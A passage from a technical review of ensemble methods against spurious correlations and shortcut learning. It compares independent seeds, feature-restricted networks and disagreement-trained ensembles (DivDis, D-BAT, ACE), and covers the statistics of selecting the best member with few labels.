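For two members 50 points apart and a 5% chance of error, this gives 36 labels. If they are only 10 points apart, it gives 877. Increasing the number of members from two to 64 at that distance raises this to 1,570, which is less than double. These figures are conservative, and the pure members above needed far fewer labels, but similarity between members increases the number of labels needed much more than having many members does. Choosing wrongly between similar members also does less harm.

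A less obvious weakness of active querying is that it can give a perfect score to a member that hasn't learned the intended feature. Suppose the ensemble consists of the digit-only member and the AND member. They disagree only on cars beside a one, so all 16 labels come from that group. The AND member gets all 16 right and the digit-only member gets them all wrong. The procedure correctly picks the AND member as the better of the two, but that member is wrong about every truck beside a zero. The digit-only member makes the same mistake, so the two never disagree about those trucks and the procedure never requests labels for them.

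The experimenter can therefore use actively chosen labels to rank the members, but not to measure the winner's accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires a separate random sample or, better, a fixed number of images from each group. A report should include both the best member's accuracy and the accuracy of the member that the procedure chose with a stated number of labels. If only the best member's accuracy is high, training produced a good member but the procedure failed to select it.

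### High scores by luck

Choosing the best of many members and then quoting its score on the same labels makes the result look better than it is. Suppose an ensemble has 64 members that all guess independently at random, and the experimenter scores them on 16 labels, eight of each kind. The chance that a particular member gets 13 or more right is

(560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.0106

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 13, 14, 15 and 16 right. The chance that at least one of the 64 does so is

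1 − (1 − 0.0106)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.50

So in about half of such experiments, the best of the 64 guessing members would score 81% or more by chance. With two members, as in most DivDis experiments, the probability is only 2%. But every member the experimenter tries counts towards the total. Ten settings of the training method with 64 guessing members each make 640 candidates, and at least one of them is almost certain to score 81% or more.

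Members of a real ensemble make many of the same mistakes, so they offer fewer independent chances than their number suggests. The calculation shows that bias is a concern with small label sets and large ensembles, but the bias shrinks quickly as the number of labels grows.

The remedy is to choose the member on one set of labels and score it on another. On 1,000 new labels, a guessing member that had scored 81% would almost certainly score between 45% and 55%. Teney and colleagues ran a demanding version of this check on PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles (art, cartoons, photographs and sketches). They trained on three of the styles, chose the best of 64 members on art, and then tested it on a different collection, VLCS. They measured how well it detected horses and people by the area under the curve, for which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 79.7, and the best of 64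 ordinary networks, chosen the same way, scored 74.6. A variant with an extra penalty had also beaten the ordinary networks on art, by 0.4 points, but it had no advantage over them on VLCS.

A fair comparison also needs a baseline ensemble with as many networks to choose from. Averaged over the four PACS styles, a randomly chosen ordinary network scored 82.0%, the best of 64 ordinary networks scored 82.9%, and the best member of the diverse ensemble scored 84.2%. The diverse ensemble's best member beat the random ordinary network by 2.2 points, but 0.9 of those points come from having 64 networks to choose from. Reporting the scores of a random member and the best member for both ensembles shows how much of the gain comes from this choice.

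In a planted-feature test, the experimenter can measure the effect of luck by training an ensemble of the same size on the control data in which only the spurious feature predicts the label. These members cannot learn the intended feature from the labels, so if the best of them still scores 58% on it, selection alone can produce a score of roughly 58%.

Finally, the whole ensemble should be trained several times with different random seeds, because the members of one ensemble are not repetitions of the experiment, particularly when the training method makes them depend on one another. In Teney and colleagues' collages, the best of eight members averaged 82.1% on the house-number picture over five runs (standard deviation 6.0 points), and the best of 16 averaged 72.1% (10.3 points). It would be odd if doubling the ensemble made it worse, and with standard deviations this large, much of the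 difference may be chance. The individual runs should also be reported, because an average of 75% could mean that every run produced a blend, or that half of the runs found the vehicle and the other half found only the digit.

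## Results for independently trained ensembles

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to run the same training program several times with different random seeds, which change only the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The members of such an independent ensemble don't influence one another, so whether any of them finds the intended feature depends on how often a single run finds it and on the number of runs.

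### How many runs it takes

Let p be the probability that one run produces a member that follows the intended feature. An ensemble of M independent runs misses the feature only if every run misses it, so it contains at least one such member with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

| Chance per run (p) | 2 runs | 5 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 41% | over 99.9% |
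| 0.01 | 2% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 10% |

If each independent run has a probability p = 0.5 of finding the intended feature, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of five runs finds it. If p is 0.01, all five runs will probably miss it, and it takes 299 runs to reach a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

The value of p is specific to one dataset and one training recipe, and averaging it over several tasks can be misleading. Suppose every run finds the intended feature in half of the tasks and no run finds it in the other half. The average p is 0.5, but an ensemble of either five or 500 runs succeeds in only half of the tasks.

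Small values of p are also hard to measure. If 20 runs in a row miss the intended feature, p could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). An experimenter who wants to know whether 100 members would be enough has to train far more than five.

### The easier feature comes first

A new seed doesn't change which feature is easier to learn, so simplicity bias can push p close to zero for every run. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) examines how this happens during training. Its inputs are strings of +1s and −1s in which some positions determine the intended feature, others determine the spurious one, and the rest are noise. In one version, each feature is a parity, the product of the values at its positions, and parities over more positions are harder to learn. The two features agree on a share λ of the examples, so they are uncorrelated at λ = 0.5 and completely correlated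 at λ = 1.

In one experiment, the spurious parity covered four positions, the intended one covered ten, and λ was 0.9. The network first learned to predict from the spurious feature alone and learned the intended feature later. Qiu and colleagues attribute this order to the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. At the start of training, the gradient is stronger for the simpler parity, by a margin that grows exponentially with the difference in complexity.

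The spurious feature then slows down the learning of the intended one. Once part of the network predicts as well as the spurious feature allows, most examples have a small error and contribute little to the gradient. Under the simplifying assumptions of Qiu and colleagues, the gradient towards the intended feature falls to

4λ(1 − λ)

of its size when the features are unrelated. That is 36% at λ = 0.9 and about 4% at λ = 0.99. Their experiments stop short of complete correlation, and even at 0.99 the network eventually learned the intended feature, given an unlimited supply of fresh examples. At λ = 1 the formula gives zero. It describes a limit that a real network approaches but never reaches, since its predictions never become completely certain. But it makes sense that learning would stall, because without exceptions the easy feature leaves almost no errors to correct.

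An ensemble member would learn the intended feature only if its random seed overcame the simpler feature's advantage at the start of training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that many seeds do. It proves that, with high probability, a strong spurious feature's contribution to a two-layer network's output grows very rapidly in the first training steps. If nearly all starting points lead to the same early growth, a hundred seeds may produce a hundred networks with the same shortcut. The theory assumes some exceptions to the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, but removing them seems unlikely to make networks more likely to learn the intended feature.

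Networks sometimes learn both features at the same time rather than one after the other. Qiu and colleagues found this with "staircase" functions, in which learning the simple parts helps with the harder ones. So a network can learn both features when they are similarly difficult.

### Equally easy features

Lee and colleagues trained two, three and five independent models on the three-dimensional version of their points task, which comes close to a case where no feature is easier than the others. Every model used a roughly equal mix of the three coordinates, instead of each settling on a different one at random, which might have let the ensembles do well.

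A flat boundary that weights the coordinates equally fits the training data, and changing the seed doesn't seem to move training far from that solution. If the test points fill a cube evenly, this boundary agrees with any one coordinate on about 71% (17/24) of them. Where the other two coordinates both indicate the opposite label, it agrees with that coordinate on only one point in six. So p can be close to zero even if training doesn't favor the wrong feature, because every run produces the same compromise between the coordinates.

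The task is tiny and the largest ensemble had five members, so the results provide little evidence about rare outcomes. Image networks can also behave differently. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023), two networks with different starting weights learned different sets of features on MultiColorMNIST, a dataset of digits with several spurious colour features. Averaging them made the ensemble less dependent on any one colour. Averaging brought no improvement on a version with a single spurious feature, which is the situation in most planted-feature tests. Even with several spurious features, two members can learn different ones and both lack the intended feature.

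### Two members on Waterbirds

Lee and colleagues compared four methods on Waterbirds-CC, where every training bird appears on its matching background. Each method had two members or output heads.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | 34.8% ± 1.0 |
| Independent ensemble, best member selected with labels | 36.0% ± 1.2 |
| Lee and colleagues' version of the method of Teney and colleagues | 33.4% ± 1.6 |
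| DivDis, which trains members to disagree on unlabelled images | 82.4% ± 1.9 |

In the first three rows, accuracy on the worst group was below the 50% expected from guessing. Selecting the better member of the independent ensemble added only 1.2 points, about as much as the variation between runs. If either member had classified by the bird, a few labels should have been enough to identify that member, and selecting it should have raised the score much more. Most likely, neither member had learned the intended feature well enough for selection to help much.

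The independent ensemble's 34.8% is well above the single ordinary network's 7.0%, but averaging two similar networks wouldn't normally make so large a difference. The two experiments probably used different settings, so it would be unwise to attribute the difference to ensembling.

Two members are a weak test of what a large independent ensemble can do. If each member has probability p = 0.1 of finding the intended feature, at least one will find it 19% of the time in an ensemble of two, but 88% of the time in an ensemble of 20. The small spread between repetitions adds a little evidence, because a single success would have noticeably raised both the average and the spread. If there were three repetitions, as in some of the other experiments, six networks all missed the feature. That would happen less than 2% of the time if p were 0.5, so a value that high is unlikely, but six failures are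 compatible with any p up to about 0.39.

The comparison is also unequal in other ways. DivDis uses unlabelled images in which birds and backgrounds no longer match, while the independent ensemble uses only the training set. Two members are also very few for the method of Teney and colleagues, who used up to 96 in their own experiments. The table shows a large advantage for DivDis with two members, but it can't show how many independent networks would match it.

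### Larger ensembles and harder shortcuts

The more recent *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests ensembles of up to eight members and varies how hard the shortcut is to learn. Its images are black silhouettes of MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of the ten digits has its own N background photographs, shared with no other digit, so the background always identifies the digit in training. To get every training label right from the background alone, a network needs to recognise only 10 photographs at N = 1 but 640 at N = 64, which makes the shortcut much harder to learn.

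For the main test, Hidayat reassigned the same photographs to other digits. The accuracies below are for a small convolutional network trained with squared error.

| Backgrounds per digit | One network | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 32 or more | over 91% | little further gain |

With the smallest values of N, the predictions matched the misleading background nearly 100% of the time, and ensembling didn't help. A network trained on digits without backgrounds reached about 94% accuracy, so the digit itself was easy enough to learn. With many backgrounds, a single network was already accurate. Extra members made a large difference only between these extremes, which fits the idea that extra seeds help when p is neither tiny nor close to one.

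These scores are for the averaged prediction, however, and Hidayat didn't report the best member. If one member in eight had used the digit at N = 1, the average would still have followed the other seven, which used the background. The gain at N = 8 is also ambiguous. Most of it came from adding the second network. If each network used only the digit or only the background, the average of two conflicting networks would follow the more confident one, so adding a second network would help only if the networks that used the digit were more confident. They may have been, or individual networks may have mixed the two features and made mistakes on different images. The accuracy of each member would help to decide between these explanations.

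The results also depend heavily on the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. At N = 8, replacing squared error with cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, reduced a single network's accuracy from 71% to about 38%, and averaging eight networks gave no improvement. The exact numbers matter less than the pattern because this is a student thesis with one artificial dataset, but it is useful evidence that averaging over the same seeds can help under one training recipe and do nothing under another.

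Other recent work casts doubt on seeds as a dependable source of variety. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) added adapters, which are small trainable parts, to a frozen pre-trained network to predict brain activity. Across 15 seeds, the changes to the weights were nearly unrelated (cosine similarity of 0.026), but the resulting changes to the predictions were highly correlated (0.934). What was specific to each seed had essentially no correlation with the brain data. Changing the pre-trained network, unlike changing the seed, improved the ensemble. The task has no planted feature, but it shows that comparing weights is a poor way to check for diversity.

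*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) points out that ensemble members differ even less when they all start from the same pre-trained weights. Many practitioners train this way, so their ensembles may be less diverse than ensembles of small networks trained from scratch, such as Hidayat's.

Some of the evidence is more positive. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) calls ensembles of randomly initialised networks "a surprisingly strong baseline" for larger image classifiers, but on joined digits and vehicles the paper relies on a special training method to overcome simplicity bias. An ensemble can be better than a single network at ordinary classification even if no member resists a strong planted shortcut. None of these experiments measures the best score among several hundred independent networks under complete correlation, so p could still be very small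 but non-zero.

### Changing the recipe

Members can also be independent without sharing a recipe. If member i finds the intended feature with probability pᵢ, the ensemble includes it with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

If four members each have a 0.01 chance of finding the intended feature and a fifth has a 0.9 chance, the chance that at least one finds it is about 90%. Adding one member trained with a well-chosen recipe can therefore help more than adding hundreds of new seeds.

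*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (Jain, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021) tests ways of limiting the features a network can use. Some networks receive only the edges that a Canny or Sobel detector extracts from an image, which removes most colour and texture. Another, BagNet, processes the image only in small patches, so it has to rely on local texture instead of overall shape.

Two standard networks trained with different seeds tended to be right about the same ordinary test images from STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was 0.21 for a Canny network and a BagNet, so changing the type of network produced much more variety than changing the seed.

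Jain and colleagues then planted a shortcut by tinting every labelled training photograph, using a different colour for each class, so the tint was perfectly correlated with the label. The test photographs had no tint. The table gives accuracies, and guessing would score 10%.

| Network | No tint in training | Tinted training images | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.7% | 14.0% | 17.6% |
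| Canny edges | 56.3% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Sobel edges | 55.5% | 55.1% | 56.1% |
| BagNet | 52.0% | 13.1% | 13.5% |

In self-training, a network labels extra images itself and then trains on its most confident guesses. Those extra images had no tint, so the results in the last column benefit from data that an ordinary independent ensemble wouldn't have. The first two columns are a cleaner comparison. Planting the tint lowered scores by about 40 points for the standard network and by less than one point for the edge-based networks.

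The test images are untinted, so they aren't conflict cases. The standard network's low score could come partly from the absence of tint, rather than from following the wrong colour. The edge-based networks' success is easier to interpret, because they did almost as well as networks trained without tinted images.

The BagNet result shows that using a different recipe isn't enough by itself to find the intended feature. Small patches preserve colour, so the BagNet could still use the tint, and it did slightly worse than the standard network. The recipe has to make the shortcut harder to use while leaving the intended feature available. An experimenter who planted the tint knows that an edge detector will do this, but a designer who doesn't know the shortcut would need a range of recipes and some luck.

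The advantage was smaller on photographs of faces. Jain and colleagues trained networks to recognise gender from 500 blond women and 500 non-blond men, so hair colour predicted gender perfectly in the training set. On the test set, a classifier that used only hair colour would score about 50%. The standard network scored 67.1%, the Canny network 80.9% and the Sobel network 82.9%. The standard network had evidently learned something besides hair colour, perhaps because gender affects many features of a face.

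Combining networks can give lower accuracy than using the best one alone. On the tinted images, the self-trained Canny network, which had avoided the shortcut, scored 57.3%, and the self-trained standard network scored 17.6%. Even the best of three ways to combine them gave only 44.3%, 13 points below the Canny network.

A restriction that helps with one shortcut can also remove the intended feature. In the version of CelebA that Daniels and colleagues use, hair colour is the intended feature and gender is the spurious one. An edge detector would remove most of the hair colour but keep the shape of the face, so a member trained on edges would be more likely to learn gender. Including a standard network in the ensemble leaves at least one member that can still use hair colour.

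## Results for ensembles trained to disagree

Disagreement training doesn't require the designer to guess which feature is the shortcut, whereas an edge detector helps against a colour shortcut only if the designer suspects that colour is the problem. It adds a loss term that penalises two members for behaving alike, while each must still predict the training labels. If the first member relies on the easy feature, the second can reduce its loss by using another one. The methods differ mainly in how they measure similarity and in whether they need unlabelled target data, where the planted and intended features don't always predict the same label.

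### Comparing gradients

The method that Teney and colleagues proposed in 2021 needs only the labelled training set. It uses the gradient of a member's output with respect to its input, which measures how much the output would change if each input value changed slightly. A member that relies on the digit in a joined picture has large gradients on the digit's pixels and small ones elsewhere. For each pair of members, the method calculates the dot product of their gradients at a training input x,

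δ(x) = ∇g₁(x) · ∇g₂(x)

and adds it, with some weight, to the usual training loss. The gradients can be taken at the pixels or at the output of a fixed encoder that all members share.

In the quadrant task, a linear member that separates left from right has the gradient (1, 0), and one that separates above from below has (0, −1), so their dot product is 0. If both members use the diagonal, each has the gradient (1, −1) and the dot product is 2. The penalty therefore favours a pair in which each member uses a different coordinate.

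In images, however, members can have unrelated gradients and still use the same feature. One could recognise the digit from its top half and the other from its bottom half. Pagliardini and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their own results with the method. They trained two members on pictures that joined a zero or one to a seven or nine. With settings that kept ordinary test accuracy near 100%, accuracy on the harder digit barely improved when the easier digit was random. Settings that put more weight on diversity reduced accuracy, and neither member learned either digit particularly well. However, two members are again very few for this method.

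### DivDis

DivDis (Lee et al., 2022) compares predictions instead of gradients. All members are heads on one shared network and train at the same time. Each training step uses a labelled batch and an unlabelled batch from the target distribution, and the loss has three parts.

1. On the labelled batch, every head gets the usual cross-entropy loss for predicting the labels.
2. On the unlabelled batch, every pair of heads gets a penalty equal to the mutual information between their predictions.
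3. Also on the unlabelled batch, each head gets a penalty if the overall proportions of its answers look implausible.

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer helps to predict the other's. If p(a, b) is the share of the batch on which the first head answers a and the second answers b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head alone, then

MI = Σ p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

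summed over all pairs of answers. Because the heads output probabilities, the method estimates p(a, b) by multiplying their probabilities for each input and averaging over the batch. The result is zero when the two heads are statistically independent. It is high when they always agree, and equally high when they always disagree.

The third part is the divergence KL(p(ŷ) ‖ p(y)) between a head's average prediction and the label proportions that the designer expects, for which the proportions in the training set are the obvious choice. It stops a head from becoming "independent" by giving the same answer to every unlabelled input. The complete loss is

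Σ cross-entropy + λ₁ Σ MI + λ₂ Σ KL

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. A step takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training because the network processes two batches.

### D-BAT

D-BAT, from Pagliardini and colleagues in the same year, trains separate networks one after another. The first network trains in the ordinary way and then stays fixed. The second minimises its own loss on the labels plus α times an agreement penalty, which for an unlabelled input x is

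A(x) = −ln [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks would give different labels if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. A third network would receive the same penalty against both earlier ones.

This penalty is meant for the worst case. The intended function could be any function that fits the training labels, so the first network might be as wrong about the target data as a network that fits those labels can be. Training a second network to differ from the first as much as possible shows how large that error could be, and gives the ensemble a member close to the intended function if the worst case is true.

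Pagliardini and colleagues also prove a small theorem. Suppose that colour and shape each take the value 0 or 1, that both equal the label in training, and that the first network uses only colour. If the unlabelled data contains only the two unseen combinations, then to disagree with the first network, the second must output 0 where colour is 1 and shape is 0, and 1 where colour is 0 and shape is 1. Together with the training labels, this makes its output equal the shape for all four combinations. The theorem describes the best possible solution, which a network might not reach.

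### ACE

ACE (Daniels et al., 2025) trains ensemble members to disagree on only part of the unlabelled data. The designer first assumes a lower bound on the mix rate, such as 0.1. Two members can disagree about an input in two ways, written (0,1) and (1,0), with the first member's answer first. At each step, the method does the following.

1. For each unlabelled input, calculate how likely the members are to give (0,1), which is p₁(0) p₂(1), and how likely they are to give (1,0), which is p₁(1) p₂(0).
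2. Select the k inputs with the highest probability of (0,1) and the k with the highest probability of (1,0), where k follows from the assumed bound and the batch size.
3. Treat the selected disagreements as if they were labels. An input selected for (0,1) adds −ln p₁(0) − ln p₂(1) to the loss, and the other group works in the same way.

The remaining unlabelled inputs add nothing. Training thus amplifies whatever small differences the members already have. The bound starts at zero and rises gradually to the assumed value, so that training does not reinforce early bad guesses. When the two kinds of conflict case may differ in frequency, as in the photographic datasets, the method pools them and selects the most likely disagreements of either kind.

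ACE also pushes predictions on the selected inputs towards 0 or 1, which moves decision boundaries away from those inputs. Daniels and colleagues hope this favours human concepts over blends, because they assume that few inputs lie on the border between, say, a car and a truck.

### One batch through three losses

Suppose the unlabelled batch contains one picture of each combination of digit and vehicle. The first member uses the digit, and gives "truck" a probability of 0.1 when the digit is zero and 0.9 when it is one. The table shows the probability of "truck" from five possible second members, followed by the disagreement part of each loss. ACE's assumed bound is 0.5 here, so it selects one picture for each kind of disagreement.

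| Second member | Zero and car | One and truck | Zero and truck | One and car | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit rule | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 1.71 | 4.82 |
| Slight use of vehicle | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.29 | 2.04 |
| Vehicle | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Opposite of digit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| "Truck" every time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 | 2.62 |

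The losses have different scales, so they can be compared only within a column. In the first three rows, all three losses fall as the second member moves from the digit to the vehicle. In the second row, ACE selects the truck beside a zero and the car beside a one, but not the familiar pairs. D-BAT also penalises agreement on the familiar pairs, although the members should agree on them.

D-BAT's penalty is therefore lowest for the member that reverses the digit. The labelled pictures make this solution less likely, because a member that answers correctly on labelled pictures of a zero with a car will usually answer correctly on unlabelled ones too. The outcome depends on α and on how easily the network can treat labelled and unlabelled pictures differently. ACE gives the vehicle member and the reversed member the same loss, so it neither encourages nor discourages reversing the digit.

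The last row shows why DivDis needs its third term, the one for label proportions. A constant answer has zero mutual information with the digit, and so does the vehicle member's answer. If the designer expects equal numbers of cars and trucks, the third term adds 0.37, before weighting, to the constant member's loss and nothing to the vehicle member's.

DivDis also has a weakness when the batch contains only conflict cases. The digit and vehicle members give opposite answers to every picture, so their mutual information is 0.22, as high as if they were identical. Pagliardini and colleagues raised this objection in 2022, using a version of the quadrant task with unlabelled points from only the two unseen quadrants. They held one boundary horizontal and rotated a second. Disagreement was greatest when the second boundary was vertical, which is correct, but mutual information was lowest when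 it was diagonal. They concluded that mutual information is the wrong measure, but the table above supports the opposite conclusion when half of the inputs are familiar. Daniels and colleagues later proved that a correct pair of members minimises DivDis's disagreement loss at only one mix rate (0.5 when both features are balanced) and D-BAT's only at a mix rate of 1. For ACE, a correct pair minimises the loss whenever each kind of conflict case is at least as common as the designer assumed.

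### The 2022 results

Lee and colleagues trained two DivDis heads on the quadrant task. At first, while the cross-entropy loss was falling, the heads learned nearly the same boundary. After about 100 steps the mutual information also began to fall, and the heads separated until one used the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. The heads also separated when noise made the intended coordinate harder to learn, so that ordinary training would have favoured the other one. In the three-coordinate version, independent networks had all blended the coordinates, but the DivDis heads came much closer to using one coordinate each.

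Lee and colleagues then trained 20 linear heads on the quadrant task. The heads' boundaries spanned the whole range of straight lines that fit the training data, from horizontal through diagonal to vertical. This is the most direct demonstration of coverage in this literature, but it is also an easy case. A straight line that separates the two training quadrants must pass through the centre, so only its angle can vary. Twenty evenly spread heads would cover the 90 degrees with gaps of less than 5 degrees. Image classifiers can differ in far more ways, and the linear heads cannot represent functions such as the AND and OR rules.

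For the joined digits and vehicles, Lee and colleagues report that the selected DivDis head reached more than 75% accuracy when digit and vehicle were perfectly correlated in training. Ordinary training, Group DRO (which concentrates on the group with the highest loss) and Just Train Twice stayed at about 50%. An AND rule would also score 75%, but the heads' separate image maps suggest that one of them had learned the vehicle. Small errors in telling cars from trucks could explain why its accuracy fell short of 100%. Accuracy for each of the four groups would show whether the head had learned the vehicle or an AND rule.

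Pagliardini and colleagues obtained similar results with D-BAT. The table shows accuracy for a single network and for the better of two D-BAT members, averaged over five seeds. The unlabelled data had the same distribution as the test data.

| Training images | Intended feature | Ordinary network | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | shape | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit with clothing | clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% |
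| Digit with vehicle | vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% |

The ordinary networks scored roughly what the spurious feature alone would give. The clothing result is the most convincing, since no even blend or AND rule could reach 94.8% on balanced data. It also shows that D-BAT can work even though half of the unlabelled pictures are familiar pairs, on which its penalty pushes in the wrong direction. The vehicle result is ambiguous for the same reason as the DivDis one. All three results also benefited from using labelled conflict cases to choose α.

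Photographs were a harder test. On CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues used four pairs of facial attributes, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Intended feature | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
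| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

DivDis improved the score by 27 to 51 points over ordinary training on three of the pairs but lowered it by about 5 points on wavy hair. The ordinary network was already well above guessing in every group on wavy hair, so it had probably learned mostly the intended feature. Keeping the better of DivDis's two heads should have preserved that performance, but neither head was as good as the ordinary network. Disagreement training can evidently damage a feature that a network would have learned anyway.

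A practitioner who can label a few target images might prefer to train on them. Lee and colleagues tested this option on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, giving each method between 4 and 128 labelled target images. One alternative to DivDis added the images to the training set and trained as usual. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained a network on the correlated data and then refitted only its last layer on a set of labelled images balanced across the groups. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either alternative with 128.

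The comparison counts only labels, but DivDis also used many unlabelled target images, which the alternatives didn't. When such images are available, the result is a good argument for using labels to choose between already trained classifiers rather than to repair a single one. A few dozen labelled images are too few to train a network to recognise birds, but enough to tell which of two classifiers already does.

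### DivDis and the gradient penalty on four features

Lee and colleagues compared their method directly with the gradient penalty on collages of four small pictures. They rewrote the penalty's code and ran both methods on collages of the original size and others twice as wide and high. The figures are the best member's accuracy on each picture, and guessing would score 50%.

| Method and collage size | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR picture |
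|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks, original | 99.7% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| DivDis, 4 heads, original | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks, larger | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads, larger | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |

On the original collages, the gradient penalty did better than DivDis on the house number and the CIFAR picture, using four times as many members. On the larger collages, it found only the digit. Its good scores at the original size make a simple programming error unlikely, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty becomes less effective as the number of input values grows. DivDis kept most of its accuracy on the larger collages, but it had access to unlabelled collages in which the four pictures were unrelated. Even then, it learned very little about the CIFAR picture. Without such unlabelled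 data, the gradient penalty is the natural choice of the two.

### Generating the target data

When target data is lacking, it can be generated. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Biases with Diverse Ensembles and Diffusion Models*, did this with a diffusion model, a network that produces images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They trained the diffusion model on the same completely correlated images as the classifiers, but it also produced combinations of features absent from the training data. These new combinations were necessary because images with matching features are useless for training an ensemble to disagree.

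How long the image generator was trained mattered. After very little training, many of the generated images combined features in new ways, but their quality was poor. After a great deal of training, the images were nearly perfect but rarely combined features in new ways. In between, the images were recognisable and some showed new combinations. This stage lasted from roughly 10 to 100 passes through the training data for simple coloured shapes, and from roughly 450 to 800 for photographs of faces. A practitioner couldn't count the new combinations in the same way, because the count relied on a classifier trained on the full, uncorrelated set of shapes. Scimeca and colleagues suggest using the ensemble's diversity and held-out accuracy as a guide to when to stop training.

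They trained ensembles of 100 networks with five different disagreement losses. Colour, orientation, scale and shape all predicted the label in the shapes dataset, and ethnicity, gender and age all predicted it in the faces dataset. They assigned each network to the feature on which it was most accurate. Without disagreement training, all 100 networks followed colour on the shapes and ethnicity on the faces.

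| Source of unlabelled images | Members following colour | Members following ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| None (no disagreement training) | 100 | 100 |
| Real images with unrelated features | 84 to 99 | 62 to 94 |
| Generated images | 89 to 96 | 77 to 98 |

The ranges cover the five losses. The abstract's claim that the method is "sufficient to remove dependence on primary shortcut cues" is too strong, because at least 77 of 100 ensemble members still follow the main cue. The results better support the claim that generated images worked almost as well as real ones on the coloured shapes and somewhat less well on the faces.

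Coverage requires only a few members that follow the intended feature. Most of the members that stopped following colour followed scale instead, and most of those that stopped following ethnicity followed gender. With generated images, no loss produced more than two members for shape or more than one for age, and the loss adapted from DivDis produced none for either. If shape had been the intended feature, the ensemble of 100 trained with that loss would have failed the test. The few members that other losses produced for shape might also have learned it poorly, because the assignment records only which feature a member follows best. Average accuracy on held-out images like those used in training also fell, from 100% to between 76% and 92% on the shapes, so some members no longer fitted the original task well.

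### What the 2025 comparison changed

The 2022 papers each tested their own method on their own selection of tasks. Daniels and colleagues tested DivDis, D-BAT and ACE on the same six completely correlated datasets: the clustered points, digits joined to clothing, digits joined to vehicles, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC-Binary. They used two members for every method and three random seeds per dataset. They matched the members to the intended and spurious features using test labels, averaged the accuracy on the two features, and reported the gain over ordinary training.

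At the usual mix rate of 0.5, ACE with an assumed bound of 0.5 did best and DivDis also performed well, but the ranking changed with the mix rate. The comparison confirmed that disagreement on unlabelled data can separate features that ordinary training does not. It extended this finding from images to text and counted both features.

Results for D-BAT were less favorable, with a small typical gain at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to training one member at a time. When one feature is much easier, the first network learns it alone and the second can learn something else. When the features are about equally easy, the first network learns a blend, such as the diagonal in the quadrant task. The second network is then trained to disagree with the diagonal, and the function that disagrees most completely is a crooked one that follows neither coordinate. Pagliardini and colleagues'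 three successes all paired a hard feature with a very easy one, so they couldn't have revealed this problem.

An experiment on the original Waterbirds supports the explanation. When both D-BAT members trained on bird labels, accuracy was 60.2% on the bird and 68.7% on the background. When the first member trained on background labels instead, the accuracies rose to 89.6% and 91.8%. A clean first member thus improved the second as well, even though the second still trained on bird labels.

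Some of the gap may still be due to how the researchers ran D-BAT. Pagliardini and colleagues found that an α of 0.0001 worked best for Waterbirds, while Daniels and colleagues used 0.15, which is 1,500 times as large. Daniels and colleagues chose their settings without target labels, and they acknowledge that their search method suits ACE better than the other two methods. They also gave each D-BAT network only half of the training passes, to keep the total the same. ACE's developers describe it as "patent pending" and have an interest in the outcome, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

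The comparison also showed that, on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis was more accurate on the intended feature than on the spurious one, which the best-member score had hidden. Both features fit the training labels equally well, so the labels do not justify this difference, and ordinary training favours the spurious feature. DivDis therefore seems to have its own bias towards the feature that the experimenters happened to choose as the intended one.

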